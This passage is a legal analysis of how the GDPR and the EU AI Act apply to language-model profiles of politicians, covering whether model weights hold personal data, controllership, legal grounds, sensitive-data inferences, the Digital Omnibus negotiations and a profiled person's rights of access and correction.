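*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published by Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that language models store no personal data. A model breaks text into fragments called tokens, such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" for the name Mia Müller, and converts them to numbers. Training then adjusts the relationships between tokens so that, in some contexts, "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would produce *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The authority considers this a pattern in language, not information about a woman called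 Mia Müller. A vehicle identification number, by contrast, exists to identify one particular vehicle and so indirectly its owner.

The authority also considers attacks that make a model reproduce its training data. EU law counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort, and these attacks require expertise, time and access to the original data for comparison. Keller still has some protection under the Hamburg position, because training on her personal data must comply with the GDPR, and so must any output about her.

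Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, took a different approach. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each model. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. The mathematical form of the parameters does not by itself make a model anonymous, because they may still hold information that someone can extract.

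The Board also says that some models can never count as anonymous, such as one designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. A model that a company trained on the speeches of members of parliament in order to profile them might well fall into this group. General chatbots do not obviously belong to it, so regulators would have to test them.

Nolte and colleagues go further and argue that some language models are themselves personal data. They give four replies to the Hamburg position. First, the format of information is irrelevant, since a JPEG image is also unreadable without software. Second, a model is unlike a statistical report because a user can type in a name and get information about that person. Third, inaccurate information can still be personal data. Finally, they edited a fact stored in GPT-J, a small open model, so that it completed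 a sentence about the American president's last name with "Macron" instead of "Trump". When they reworded the prompt, the edited model still answered "Trump".

This experiment is good evidence that a model can hold an association about a named person and that removing it is difficult. But it used only one very well-known fact, and it can't show whether such an association "relates to" a person in the legal sense. Hamburg's best reply is that weights differ from encrypted text because no key restores the whole training set. That is true, but Keller is harmed if a user can obtain information about her, even if the rest of the training set can't be recovered.

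*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that the prompt is what makes a person identifiable, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely such a prompt is in each use of the model. A chatbot open to the public will receive prompts containing politicians' names, but a model that only sorts a warehouse's invoices may never receive one. The CJEU's 2025 judgment gives this view some support, although the case was not about language models. The court held that pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names, can be personal data for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

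Under the EDPB's test, a chatbot that gives a recognizable account of a real prime minister will be hard to classify as anonymous. The evidence is weaker for someone as obscure as Keller. Staufer and colleagues found that models sometimes made confident guesses about people who did not exist, for example that they were ambidextrous. A plausible description of Keller could also be a guess. The chatbot's description would still be a claim about a real person, but it would not prove that the model's weights held any information about her.

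The law was still unsettled in late 2026. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) concludes that existing data protection law does not directly establish how to classify information held in a model's parameters. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymization on July 7, 2026 and opened them to public consultation (*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, 2026). A proposed reform of the GDPR was also under negotiation, though White reported in October 2026 that member states wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

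### Who is the controller?

The controller is usually an organization, because employees follow its instructions. Two or more parties can also be controllers jointly. Nolte and colleagues write that independent researchers can be controllers themselves, and mention that Belgium's regulator penalized an individual researcher in 2022 over the use of Twitter data for political profiling.

Article 2(2)(c) exempts private users from the GDPR when they act "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A voter who asks a chatbot about Keller out of curiosity and mentions the answer at dinner is almost certainly exempt. The exemption ends if the voter publishes the answer. In Lindqvist (2003), the CJEU refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a website that anyone could read.

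The voter's exemption doesn't cover the company behind the chatbot. Under a recital, the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for personal or household processing. The company is clearly the controller for training if it chose the data and the aims. It is probably a controller for the answers too, because it selected the training data, designed the product and decided whether the chatbot answers questions about people's characters. The company could argue that the voter determined the purpose by choosing the name and the question, and courts may need to decide how far it shares the controller's role with users. *Do LLMs store personal data?*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is part of a series that treats the user's status as a separate question.

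Other situations involve more than one organization. The table gives the most likely result for each, assuming that everyone is subject to EU law.

| What happens to the profile of Keller | Who is likely to answer for it | Likely exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A voter reads it and tells nobody | The chatbot company | Household, for the voter only |
| The voter posts it on an open blog | The voter for the post, and the company for the original answer | Perhaps journalism |
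| A newspaper prints it in an article | The newspaper for the article | Journalism, to the extent that national law provides |
| A rival's campaign puts it in a leaflet | The campaign | Probably none, though free expression still counts |
| A company sells it to lobbyists | The seller, and each lobbyist for its own use | None |

The newspaper, the campaign and the seller may all use someone else's model through a paid business service. The developer is then often a processor, which handles data on the customer's instructions, but it remains the controller for the training it did for its own purposes.

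Regulators disagree about whether a customer has to worry about how the developer trained the model. Hamburg's data protection authority thinks that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB thinks that it might, if the model still contains personal data. It expects customers to carry out an appropriate check, and to be more thorough when the intended use is riskier, as it would be for a company that sells psychological profiles.

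### Journalism, scholarship and art

Article 85 of the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary to do so, national laws must exempt journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression from parts of the regulation. The exemptions can remove most of the ordinary duties, including the duties to have a legal ground and to let the subject see the data. They differ between countries, so the same article about Keller could be lawful in one member state and need more justification in another.

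According to a recital, courts should interpret "journalism" broadly. In Buivids (2019), a Latvian man had filmed police officers at a station and put the video on YouTube. The CJEU held that he could qualify for the journalistic exemption without being a professional journalist, if his only aim was to give the public information, opinions or ideas. A blogger who uses a model to write about Keller's record might therefore qualify too. A novelist who invents an inner life for a minister has a claim to the artistic exemption, and a political scientist who rates 600 legislators has a claim to the academic one.

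The chatbot company is much less likely to be able to rely on Article 85. In Google Spain (2014), the CJEU thought that the publisher of a web page might be processing data for journalism, but that a search engine did not appear to be. A chatbot that answers any question has no editor who decides that a profile of Keller is worth publishing. The company could argue that the answer itself informs the public, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

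### Finding a legal ground

A controller without an exemption needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. The grounds rank equally, but most do not fit a profile of Keller.

Consent is normally absent because nobody asks Keller, and standing for parliament is not specific or informed enough to count as consent. A chatbot company could not easily ask for it, since it does not know whose name a user will type next, and it would have to stop if she withdrew her consent. A contract is a ground only if the person profiled is a party to it or has asked for steps toward one, so the user's subscription is not a ground for profiling Keller. No law obliges the company to profile her, and doing so is not necessary to protect anyone's life. The public-task ground could help a university or ministry with a task laid down by law, but is unlikely to help a private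 company.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The EDPB's opinion describes a three-step test, and a controller must pass every step. First, the controller's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, meaning that it works and no less intrusive method would do. Third, the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the controller's interest.

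Suppose a voters' charity uses a model to describe how members of the transport committee question witnesses. It gives the model the official transcripts of 20 public hearings and publishes each description with quotations and links. Helping voters compare candidates before an election is a lawful and definite interest. The charity needs the transcripts for this and doesn't use unnecessary material, such as Keller's holiday photographs. Keller must expect people to judge her conduct in public hearings. An editor checks each description against the transcript, and Keller's office can add a reply. This processing plausibly passes, but the charity would have a much weaker case if it added that Keller interrupts people because she craves approval.

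Suppose a company sells lobbyists a profile of every member of parliament. The company uses posts, interviews and photographs to score each member's need for approval and fear of conflict, and recommends the best moment to apply pressure. It may pass the first step, because making money can be a legitimate interest if the business is lawful.

The company's profile of Keller plausibly fails the test. It has a serious problem with necessity, because lobbyists can prepare for a meeting less intrusively by reading her votes and published positions. It is also doubtful that the method works, since most studies of prompted models have found only weak correlations with people's test scores. The case is weaker still when the company's interests are weighed against Keller's. The company has no relationship with her, gathers a lot of material about her from unrelated settings, and designs the result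 for use against her. She would hardly expect this when she posts a picture of a new tram. Safeguards such as deleting old scores would not help much, because the product is meant to exploit her weaknesses.

A general chatbot falls between the two. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant may be a legitimate interest, but a company can provide one without offering guesses about private motives. The company can strengthen its case by blocking the most harmful kinds of claim, which the EDPB would count as mitigation if the law did not already require it. The opinion leaves profiling and sensitive data outside its analysis, so it does not settle the question for profiles. A claim about Keller's health or religion would also need an exception under Article 9, which protects such data more strictly.

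### Claims that nobody can check

A legal ground is not enough, because Article 5 sets principles that apply to all processing. One of these, fairness, rules out processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the person. A chatbot that presents "low in agreeableness" as a measurement when it is repeating a reputation is arguably misleading. Saying that the answer reflects what people have written could make it fairer.

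Purpose limitation means that a controller must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Public personal data are still protected, so a developer that collects Keller's posts needs a purpose. The EDPB expects some detail about it even during development, such as the type of model and what it should be able to do. If the stated purpose is only "building a useful assistant", Keller can learn very little from it about whether strangers will be able to request an assessment of her emotional stability.

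The accuracy principle is the hardest to apply, because no record comparable to a birth certificate can settle whether someone is "driven by a need for approval". Even an error that is easy to verify can be hard to get corrected. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), from the Austrian privacy organization noyb, describes how ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birthday for a public figure. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date and could only block all information about him.

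In *Nowak*, the CJEU held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, which partly solves the problem. Nowak's wrong exam answers were accurate personal data because they correctly recorded how much he knew on the day. An examiner's comment would be inaccurate if it did not record what the examiner thought. By this reasoning, a newspaper's statement that a columnist considers Keller vain is accurate if the columnist does consider her vain.

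This reasoning does not transfer well to a chatbot. The columnist has an opinion that the sentence can express accurately or inaccurately, whereas a model may generate "vain" in one conversation and "modest" in the next. A company's log of the answer is an accurate record of what the model generated, but the user wanted to know about Keller, and for that purpose the claim has to be accurate about her. If the controller can't support the claim, the safest courses are to attribute it to someone who holds that opinion, replace it with the observable behavior behind it, or leave it out.

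### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two researchers at Oxford, argued that the GDPR protects people poorly against what others infer about them. They read YS and Nowak as leaving the quality of assessments largely outside data protection law, so that a person can correct the facts that go into an inference but has little power over the conclusion. (Nolte and colleagues list the two among those who deny that models are personal data, which is a separate dispute.)

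Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputation, are difficult to verify, and are used for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

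The seller of profiles to lobbyists would struggle to meet these requirements. It would have to explain why a photograph of a tram is an acceptable basis for scoring Keller's need for approval, and no study has established that a model can measure that need in politicians. The charity could meet the requirements fairly easily by pointing to its transcripts. The proposal would therefore shift attention from whether Keller can disprove a claim to whether the controller can justify it, which is an advantage for claims about motives.

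One objection to the proposal is that regulators can already ask most of these questions under the requirements of fairness, accuracy and demonstrable compliance, so better enforcement might achieve much the same result without a new right. "Reasonable" is also vague, and a method that is reliable across thousands of people can still be wrong about Keller. The most serious objection is that politicians could demand a statistical justification for every unflattering inference, and so silence critics much as a consent requirement would. Limiting the right to important decisions would avoid some of this, but voting is an important decision too. Lawmakers would have to exempt journalism and political argument, and then decide whether the exemption covers a chatbot's answer to a voter.

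## When does a profile count as specially protected data?

A company with a good case under legitimate interests may still have no right to process some claims about Anna Keller. Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these special-category or sensitive data. To process them, a controller needs both an ordinary legal ground and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2), which do not include legitimate interests.

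Personality is not on the list of sensitive data. The list goes back to a 1981 Council of Europe convention on data protection, and lawmakers have since added trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data.

The categories also don't depend on how hurtful a statement is. A newspaper's mention that the winner of a television baking contest is allergic to nuts is health data, which Article 9 protects, but a chatbot's claim that the winner is cold, vain and manipulative is ordinary personal data.

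Health is the category that matters most for psychological profiles, because the GDPR's definition expressly includes mental health. The CJEU also interprets health data broadly. In Lindqvist, it held that a church volunteer had published health data when she wrote on her web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was on half-time medical leave.

### How inference brings a profile in

A profile can come under Article 9 without explicitly stating any of the sensitive information the article lists. In OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija (2022), the CJEU considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people who received public funds to declare their private interests. The country's ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. Readers can often work out someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name,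 even though the name is not sensitive in itself. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the court therefore applied Article 9 to any personal data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly.

A clue to Keller's health gets the same treatment under Article 9 as a clue to her religion, even though the article words the two differently. It refers to data "revealing" beliefs and political opinions but to data "concerning" health and sex life, and "concerning" could require a more direct link. The CJEU rejected this distinction because it would have made protection depend on the type of sensitive data.

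Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023) arose from a dispute between Facebook's owner and Germany's competition authority. Meta linked users' accounts to their visits to other websites and apps, some of which dealt with health or religion. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the CJEU ruled that such data can be sensitive even if the company isn't seeking sensitive information, and even if the information revealed is incorrect. A chatbot company therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that it didn't intend its product to diagnose politicians.

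Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition. Web pages about Keller that a developer collects for training may well form such a batch. A finished profile is easier to divide, since the developer could block a sentence about depression and leave the rest.

Lindenapotheke (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines online. Each order contained a name, an address and a product. An order was evidence, but not proof, that the buyer had a particular complaint, because the product might have been for a relative. The CJEU held that it was still health data, regardless of how serious the complaint was.

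### False statements and invented diagnoses

A language model can generate a diagnosis that has no basis at all, so it matters whether Article 9 covers false claims about health.

The CJEU's *X v Russmedia Digital* (2025) comes close to settling the matter. A user of a Romanian online marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, using her photographs and telephone number. The court held that data about someone's sex life or sexual orientation remain sensitive even when they are untrue and harmful.

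An invented diagnosis, such as depression, is very probably health data, although this part of the judgment mentions only sex life and sexual orientation and so does not literally cover it. The court derived this part from its broad definition of sensitive data, which applies to every category in Article 9, and it had already treated accuracy as irrelevant in the Meta case. It would be odd if Keller had more protection against a false claim about her sex life than against one about her mental health.

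Under *Russmedia*, a controller that operates a marketplace must also check whether an advertisement contains sensitive data before publishing it and, if so, whether the advertiser is the person it describes. If someone else placed it, the operator must refuse to publish it unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. Although the Romanian operator had not written the advertisement or known that it was false, it was a controller because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and helped determine how they reached the public.

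A chatbot company has more influence over its chatbot's answers than a marketplace has over its customers' advertisements, because the company's own model generates the answers. But each answer goes to one user, whereas anyone could open the advertisement. No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot company must screen answers for sensitive claims in the same way.

### Six statements about Keller

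The table classifies six statements a chatbot might make about Keller, leaving aside any exceptions. The degrees of certainty are estimates because the leading cases did not involve chatbots.

| Statement | Sensitive data? | Main reason | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extraverted" | No | It describes an ordinary trait that is not on the Article 9 list | Very high |
| "High in narcissism", meaning the trait | Probably not | Everyone has some level of the trait, and a high score is not a diagnosis | Moderate |
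| "Has narcissistic personality disorder" | Yes | It is a psychiatric diagnosis, even if the model invented it | Very high |
| "Probably depressed" | Yes | It names an illness, and the hedge does not change the subject | High |
| "Privately an atheist" | Yes | It reveals a belief about religion | High |
| "Conservative by temperament" | Depends on context | It could describe caution or political opinions | Low |

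Whether a description of narcissism counts as health data could depend on the surrounding text. A chatbot that defines narcissism as a trait and describes Keller's love of applause is discussing her personality. If it also mentions symptoms or treatment, most readers will think of a disorder, and the passage probably becomes health data. Someone could also argue that a high trait score indirectly reveals health information because it makes the disorder more likely, just as the partner's name indirectly revealed sensitive information in OT. That would extend the ruling a long way, but the argument is a reason not to be too confident that trait descriptions fall outside health data.

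The sentence calling Keller "probably depressed" states a conclusion about her mental health, so the reader doesn't have to deduce anything. A company would therefore have a weak defense if it argued that Lindenapotheke was different because the pharmacy's customers had really ordered medicine, while the claim about Keller may be a guess based on two canceled events.

Article 9 of the GDPR protects "religious or philosophical beliefs", which probably covers atheism even though an atheist has no religious belief. The European Court of Human Rights explained in Kokkinakis v. Greece (1993) that freedom of religion also matters to atheists and agnostics, and the CJEU would probably take the same view of the GDPR.

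The meaning of "conservative by temperament" depends on the surrounding text and on Keller's party. If the next sentence is about her preference for well-tested railway signals, "conservative" just means cautious. If she belongs to a conservative party, the phrase may reveal a political opinion, though one she has already made public. If she sits for a left-wing party, readers may conclude that her real opinions differ from her official ones. In that case a court would have good reason to apply Article 9.

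### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the basic list in Article 9 when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020, including OT and the later cases on inference. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, set out a narrower test in guidance on special-category data that predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

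According to the ICO, whether an inference counts as special-category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organization draws it deliberately. An educated guess normally doesn't count, but it does if the organization sets out to make it or treats the person differently because of it. For example, many surnames suggest a religion or an ethnic origin, but the ICO does not treat every list of names as special-category data for that reason.

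The British and European tests give much the same result when a model explicitly answers a user who asks whether Keller is depressed, because the user wants the inference and the model supplies it. The tests differ more for raw material such as a spreadsheet of her canceled events. In Britain the spreadsheet would probably be ordinary personal data until someone used it to judge her health. In the EU it might be health data from the start, because the CJEU does not consider what the controller intended.

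### Consent and information made public

Most of the ten exceptions are of little use for profiling a politician. One allows political parties and religious bodies to process sensitive data about their own members, former members and regular contacts, but they need consent to disclose the data to outsiders. Others cover matters such as employment law, medical care and legal claims. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in law, so a company cannot rely on voters' interest alone. Journalists may be able to use the separate exemption under Article 85.

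Explicit consent works if Keller takes part. She might hire a consultant to prepare her for a televised debate and sign a statement allowing the consultant to assess her anxiety with a model. That consent would cover only the agreed use, and she could withdraw it. A stranger who types her name into a chatbot does not have her consent.

The other exception that might apply is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Keller must have made the data public herself, so a leaked medical record does not qualify however widely it circulates. The CJEU interpreted the exception strictly in the Meta case. It held that visiting a website does not make the visit public, and that pressing a "like" button makes the resulting data public only if the user has made a clear and informed choice to let an unlimited number of people see it.

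Keller's party membership qualifies, because she stood for election under the party's name. But suppose she also chose a parliamentary oath that leaves out God. Her choice is public, and a chatbot may report it. Concluding that she is an atheist goes further, since some believers choose a secular oath to keep religion out of parliament.

The CJEU made a similar distinction in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), a case brought by Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion while criticizing Meta's use of personal data. The Austrian supreme court asked the CJEU whether such a statement allows a company to process other data about the speaker's sexual orientation for personalized advertising.

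In October 2024, the CJEU ruled that one public statement by Schrems did not permit Meta to gather further data on the subject from other websites and apps and analyze them for advertising. The court accepted that he might have made the fact itself public, but left the Austrian court to decide whether he had. It also ruled that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. This follows from data minimization, the principle that controllers may process only the data they need for their purpose.

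Suppose Keller tells an interviewer that a doctor treated her for depression ten years ago. A chatbot may repeat this if the company has an ordinary legal ground and the answer is fair and accurate. By the reasoning in *Schrems*, the interview does not allow the company to estimate from her canceled events and posting habits whether she is depressed now.

The comparison with Meta is imperfect because Meta wanted to sell advertising, while a chatbot company can argue that it is informing voters, so a court might give freedom of expression more weight. Even so, an interview about a past illness is poor evidence of Keller's present health, so an estimate based on it would be hard to justify under the accuracy principle.

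### How broad should the category be?

Some lawyers worry that the CJEU has made almost all personal data sensitive. Inside Privacy suggests that even a photo on a company's social media page might now reveal protected information. It also describes a tension between the court's approach and the EDPB's video guidelines, which treat footage as special-category data only if someone uses it to deduce such information. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* (2024), a commentary on Lindenapotheke, asks what limits, if any, the notion of sensitive data still has.

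The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove rejects separate categories for sensitive data. He argued in 2024 that they no longer make sense because algorithms can infer sensitive facts from so much ordinary data, and that lawmakers should regulate according to harm and risk instead.

A simple calculation shows why the worry is serious. Suppose again that 5% of people in Keller's position have depression, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that low extraversion is twice as common among people with depression as among others. A trait score that places Keller low on extraversion then doubles the odds to 2 to 19, and the probability becomes:

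2 / (2 + 19) ≈ 10%

The numbers are invented, but if any increase in probability were enough to make a trait health data, "introverted" would qualify, and so might most personality traits. The CJEU has not set a minimum probability. In Lindenapotheke, it was at least quite likely that many customers were buying medicine for themselves, so a court could treat a weak statistical association differently without overruling that case.

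Defenders of the broad reading reply that companies could easily evade a narrow one. A company that sells profiles to lobbyists could replace the word "depressed" with a score for "withdrawal and low energy", and its customers would understand what the score meant. In *Russmedia*, the CJEU reasoned that processing sensitive data can interfere very seriously with private life, so enhanced protection requires a broad definition. This argument is stronger for language models, because they can draw conclusions from small cues that a human reader would miss.

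The two sides disagree mainly about source material and labels that only indirectly reveal sensitive traits. A chatbot's statement that someone is "probably depressed" is health data on either reading. But if Article 9 applied strictly to everything a model learns from, developers could hardly train on newspapers, which often mention people's politics, religion and illnesses.

The CJEU avoided a comparable result for search engines in GC and Others v CNIL (2019). It held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within the limits of its role, when someone asks it to remove a link. The operator must then decide whether keeping the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. Chatbot companies can reasonably argue for similar treatment during training, when they cannot check every page, but the argument is weaker for answers because their own models generate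 them.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are now negotiating changes to Article 9 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A European Commission draft that leaked in early November 2025 would have reversed much of the case law on inference by limiting the main categories to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact about a particular person. Under that draft, a profile that called someone "probably depressed" would most likely still have counted as sensitive data, but one that called them "withdrawn and low in energy" might not have.

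The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal on November 19, 2025. The published text kept the existing categories and added two exceptions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes one as covering biometric authentication under the user's sole control. The other covers sensitive data that end up in AI systems, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* identifies it as a new Article 9(2)(k).

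According to a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the AI exception would apply only if the controller does not intend to process sensitive data but some remain anyway. Under the Commission's text, developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would have to protect the data from disclosure and prevent the system from using them to produce outputs.

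This exception could help a developer that unintentionally trained a model on an article about Keller's illness, but it would not help the developer justify an answer that discloses the illness. It also would not help a company that sells mental-health scores, because that company processes sensitive data on purpose.

Several governments disliked the proposal. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. By March 2026, an early Council draft had removed several of the Commission's other changes, including a new definition of personal data. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

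The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to White, the position allows sensitive data to be used in biometric verification and AI training, with added safeguards, so it keeps the idea of an AI exception. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) reports that it also lets companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, though people have a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

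The European Parliament has not agreed on a position. *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026) describes the first draft report, which Parliament's negotiators presented on July 13, 2026. Other members then submitted more than 1,500 amendments, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). The two lead negotiators strongly disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the center-right European People's Party (EPP) wants real deregulation.

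Parliament had planned to settle its position in February 2027, but that date may slip. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on December 7, 2026 that the talks had paused because of divisions within the EPP. Negotiations with the Council can begin only once Parliament has a position, and the current Article 9 applies in the meantime.

A separate law, the AI Omnibus, received the Council's final approval in 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), it permits processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as "strictly necessary". A company might need data on politicians' religion to test whether its model rates members of one faith as less honest. This permission would not cover telling a user Keller's faith.

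### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, has banned a form of social scoring since February 2, 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time using their social behavior or their known, inferred or predicted personality characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or unjustified by the person's behavior.

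A bank might break this rule if it refused Keller a loan because a model had rated several years of her political posts as impulsive. An ordinary chatbot answer is much further from breaking it, since it usually involves no evaluation over time and leads to no particular treatment. A political party that ranked its members for years using a model's assessments of their character would come closer to breaking the rule, though it could argue that political conduct is relevant to choosing candidates.

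The Act also bans AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An anti-corruption agency therefore could not use Dark Triad scores alone to rank legislators by how likely they are to take bribes. It could use AI to support a human investigation that already rested on objective facts, such as unexplained payments to Keller's account. The ban would rarely affect a voter who asks a chatbot whether Keller seems corrupt, because the Act's duties for users do not apply to people acting for purely personal reasons.

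## What can the profiled person do about it, in Europe and in the United States?

Regulators can enforce data protection law without Anna Keller's help, but they are unlikely to start with one politician's profile. She will probably have to act herself, and first she has to find out what chatbots generate about her.

### Finding out

The obvious method is to ask a chatbot. One answer is weak evidence, though, because a claim may appear in some conversations and not in others. Suppose a chatbot calls Keller "narcissistic" in 5% of its answers. The chance that she sees the claim at least once in n separate conversations is:

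1 − 0.95ⁿ

She has about a 40% chance with ten conversations and would need about 60 for a 95% chance. She would also have to repeat the test for every chatbot and after every update.

Staufer and colleagues built LMP2, a browser tool that makes this kind of self-audit more systematic. It covers 50 attributes, such as date of birth, occupation and phone number. If Keller used to be an engineer and wants to check her occupation, she enters her full name and "engineer". The tool shortens "engineer" to "en" and puts it at the end of a short sentence about her occupation. It also makes versions that each end in one of 20 random two-letter fragments instead, varies the wording, and prompts the model to complete the last word.

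The tool counts an answer as a strong association if it recurs across fragments and wordings. It also compares the results with those for a generic person, which helps separate what the model associates with Keller's name from what it would generate about anybody. The method is indirect because chatbot companies' interfaces report probabilities only for text that the model itself generates, so an outsider can't directly get the probability of a sentence such as "Anna Keller is an engineer".

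All five commercial models and three small open ones in the study were more confident about the famous people than about the invented names. The commercial models had high precision on public figures' religion, political party and sexual orientation, well above their overall performance. Across all attributes, Grok-3 had an F1 score of .54, GPT-5 scored .47, and the small Ministral 8B scored only .16. Net worth and step-parents were especially difficult.

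Every model except Ministral 8B confidently favored some answers even about invented people, so a high confidence score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about Keller.

In a survey of 155 ordinary EU residents, 60% said they would like a tool like LMP2. Respondents worried most about their phone number, medical conditions and home address, yet fewer than 3% of the people who later used LMP2 chose to test their phone number or a medical condition. This may be one reason they considered so few of the outputs privacy violations, though most still wanted to be able to correct or erase them. GPT-4o's answers about these users were right 45% of the time on average.

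Even a correct and consistent answer doesn't show whether the model memorized, inferred or guessed it. GPT-4o was right about participants' sexual orientation in 82.9% of cases. If 90% of them were heterosexual, an invented but plausible figure, a model that always answered "heterosexual" would have been right more often. But the chance of guessing a full date of birth is less than 1 in 35,000, so a correct date suggests that it was in the training data.

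A name can also reveal a lot about a person. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for the others.

Traits usually have no correct answer to start from. "Ambitious" fits most politicians, so a model could apply it to Keller without having learned anything about her. LMP2 does not test such claims, because its attributes are mostly facts that people can check.

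### Information and access

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a company that obtains personal data about Keller from someone else must inform her. The CJEU held in Másdi (2024) that this article also covers data a controller generates itself. But the duty does not apply if informing people individually would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a developer that trains on billions of web pages will rely on that exception. The developer must then make the information public instead. Keller may learn from a privacy policy that the company uses "publicly available information", but not that its chatbot calls her narcissistic.

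Under the right of access in Article 15, Keller can demand a copy of her personal data and any available information about their source, and the company normally has a month to reply. This should work quite well against a company that sells profiles to lobbyists, because such a company has a file with her scores in it. However, the company may resist. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) cites research showing that companies often treat inferences as trade secrets and withhold them from people who request access.

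A chatbot company may have no such file, because the model writes the profile only when a user asks for it. The company's only copies may be in users' conversations, and searching all of those for Keller's name would intrude on the users' privacy.

Keller could argue that the model itself contains data about her, but the company may reply that it can't find them. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French regulator, the CNIL, largely accepts this reply. According to the CNIL's guidance, a controller cannot generally identify a particular person within a model today. The paper warns that this could become a dangerous loophole. Keller would certainly find the company's reply odd, since the model describes her character whenever someone types her name.

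### What it means to correct an opinion

Article 16 lets Keller demand the correction of inaccurate personal data. This is simple if a chatbot gets her birthday wrong, because she can prove the correct date by sending a copy of her passport.

Häuselmann and Custers argue that inferences rarely allow either kind of proof. They derive a standard of objective verifiability from European and national case law. It requires the person to support a correction with evidence that others can check. A prediction that Keller will leave politics within five years fails this standard because nobody can verify it yet. Claims about what she felt during a debate also fail it, because only she knows what she felt, and her statement is the best evidence available but not objective.

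"Driven by a need for approval" is at least as difficult to dispute. Keller can't prove that she has no such need. If she asks the company to write "driven by concern for public finances" instead, she can't prove that either. A personality test could help her dispute "low in agreeableness", but the company might answer that it was describing her reputation. She could dispute a diagnosis with a doctor's letter, but that would mean giving health data to the company she is complaining about.

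The CJEU has limited how much proof a controller may demand. In the Deldits case, described by the legal publisher Lexxion, Hungary had registered a refugee as female and refused to change the entry to male without proof of surgery. The court ruled in 2025 that a person may have to provide relevant and sufficient evidence of an error, but that a state may not insist on proof of surgery. The ruling makes excessive demands for evidence easier to challenge, but it doesn't help much when no evidence could settle the matter.

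Scholars also disagree about whether the right covers opinions. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the CJEU's case law as mostly excluding them. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) argues that the accuracy principle does and should apply to opinions. Häuselmann and Custers agree that the right extends to opinions and inferences, but don't think it lets people rewrite value judgments. If Keller made a columnist replace "vain" with "modest", she would interfere with the columnist's freedom of expression.

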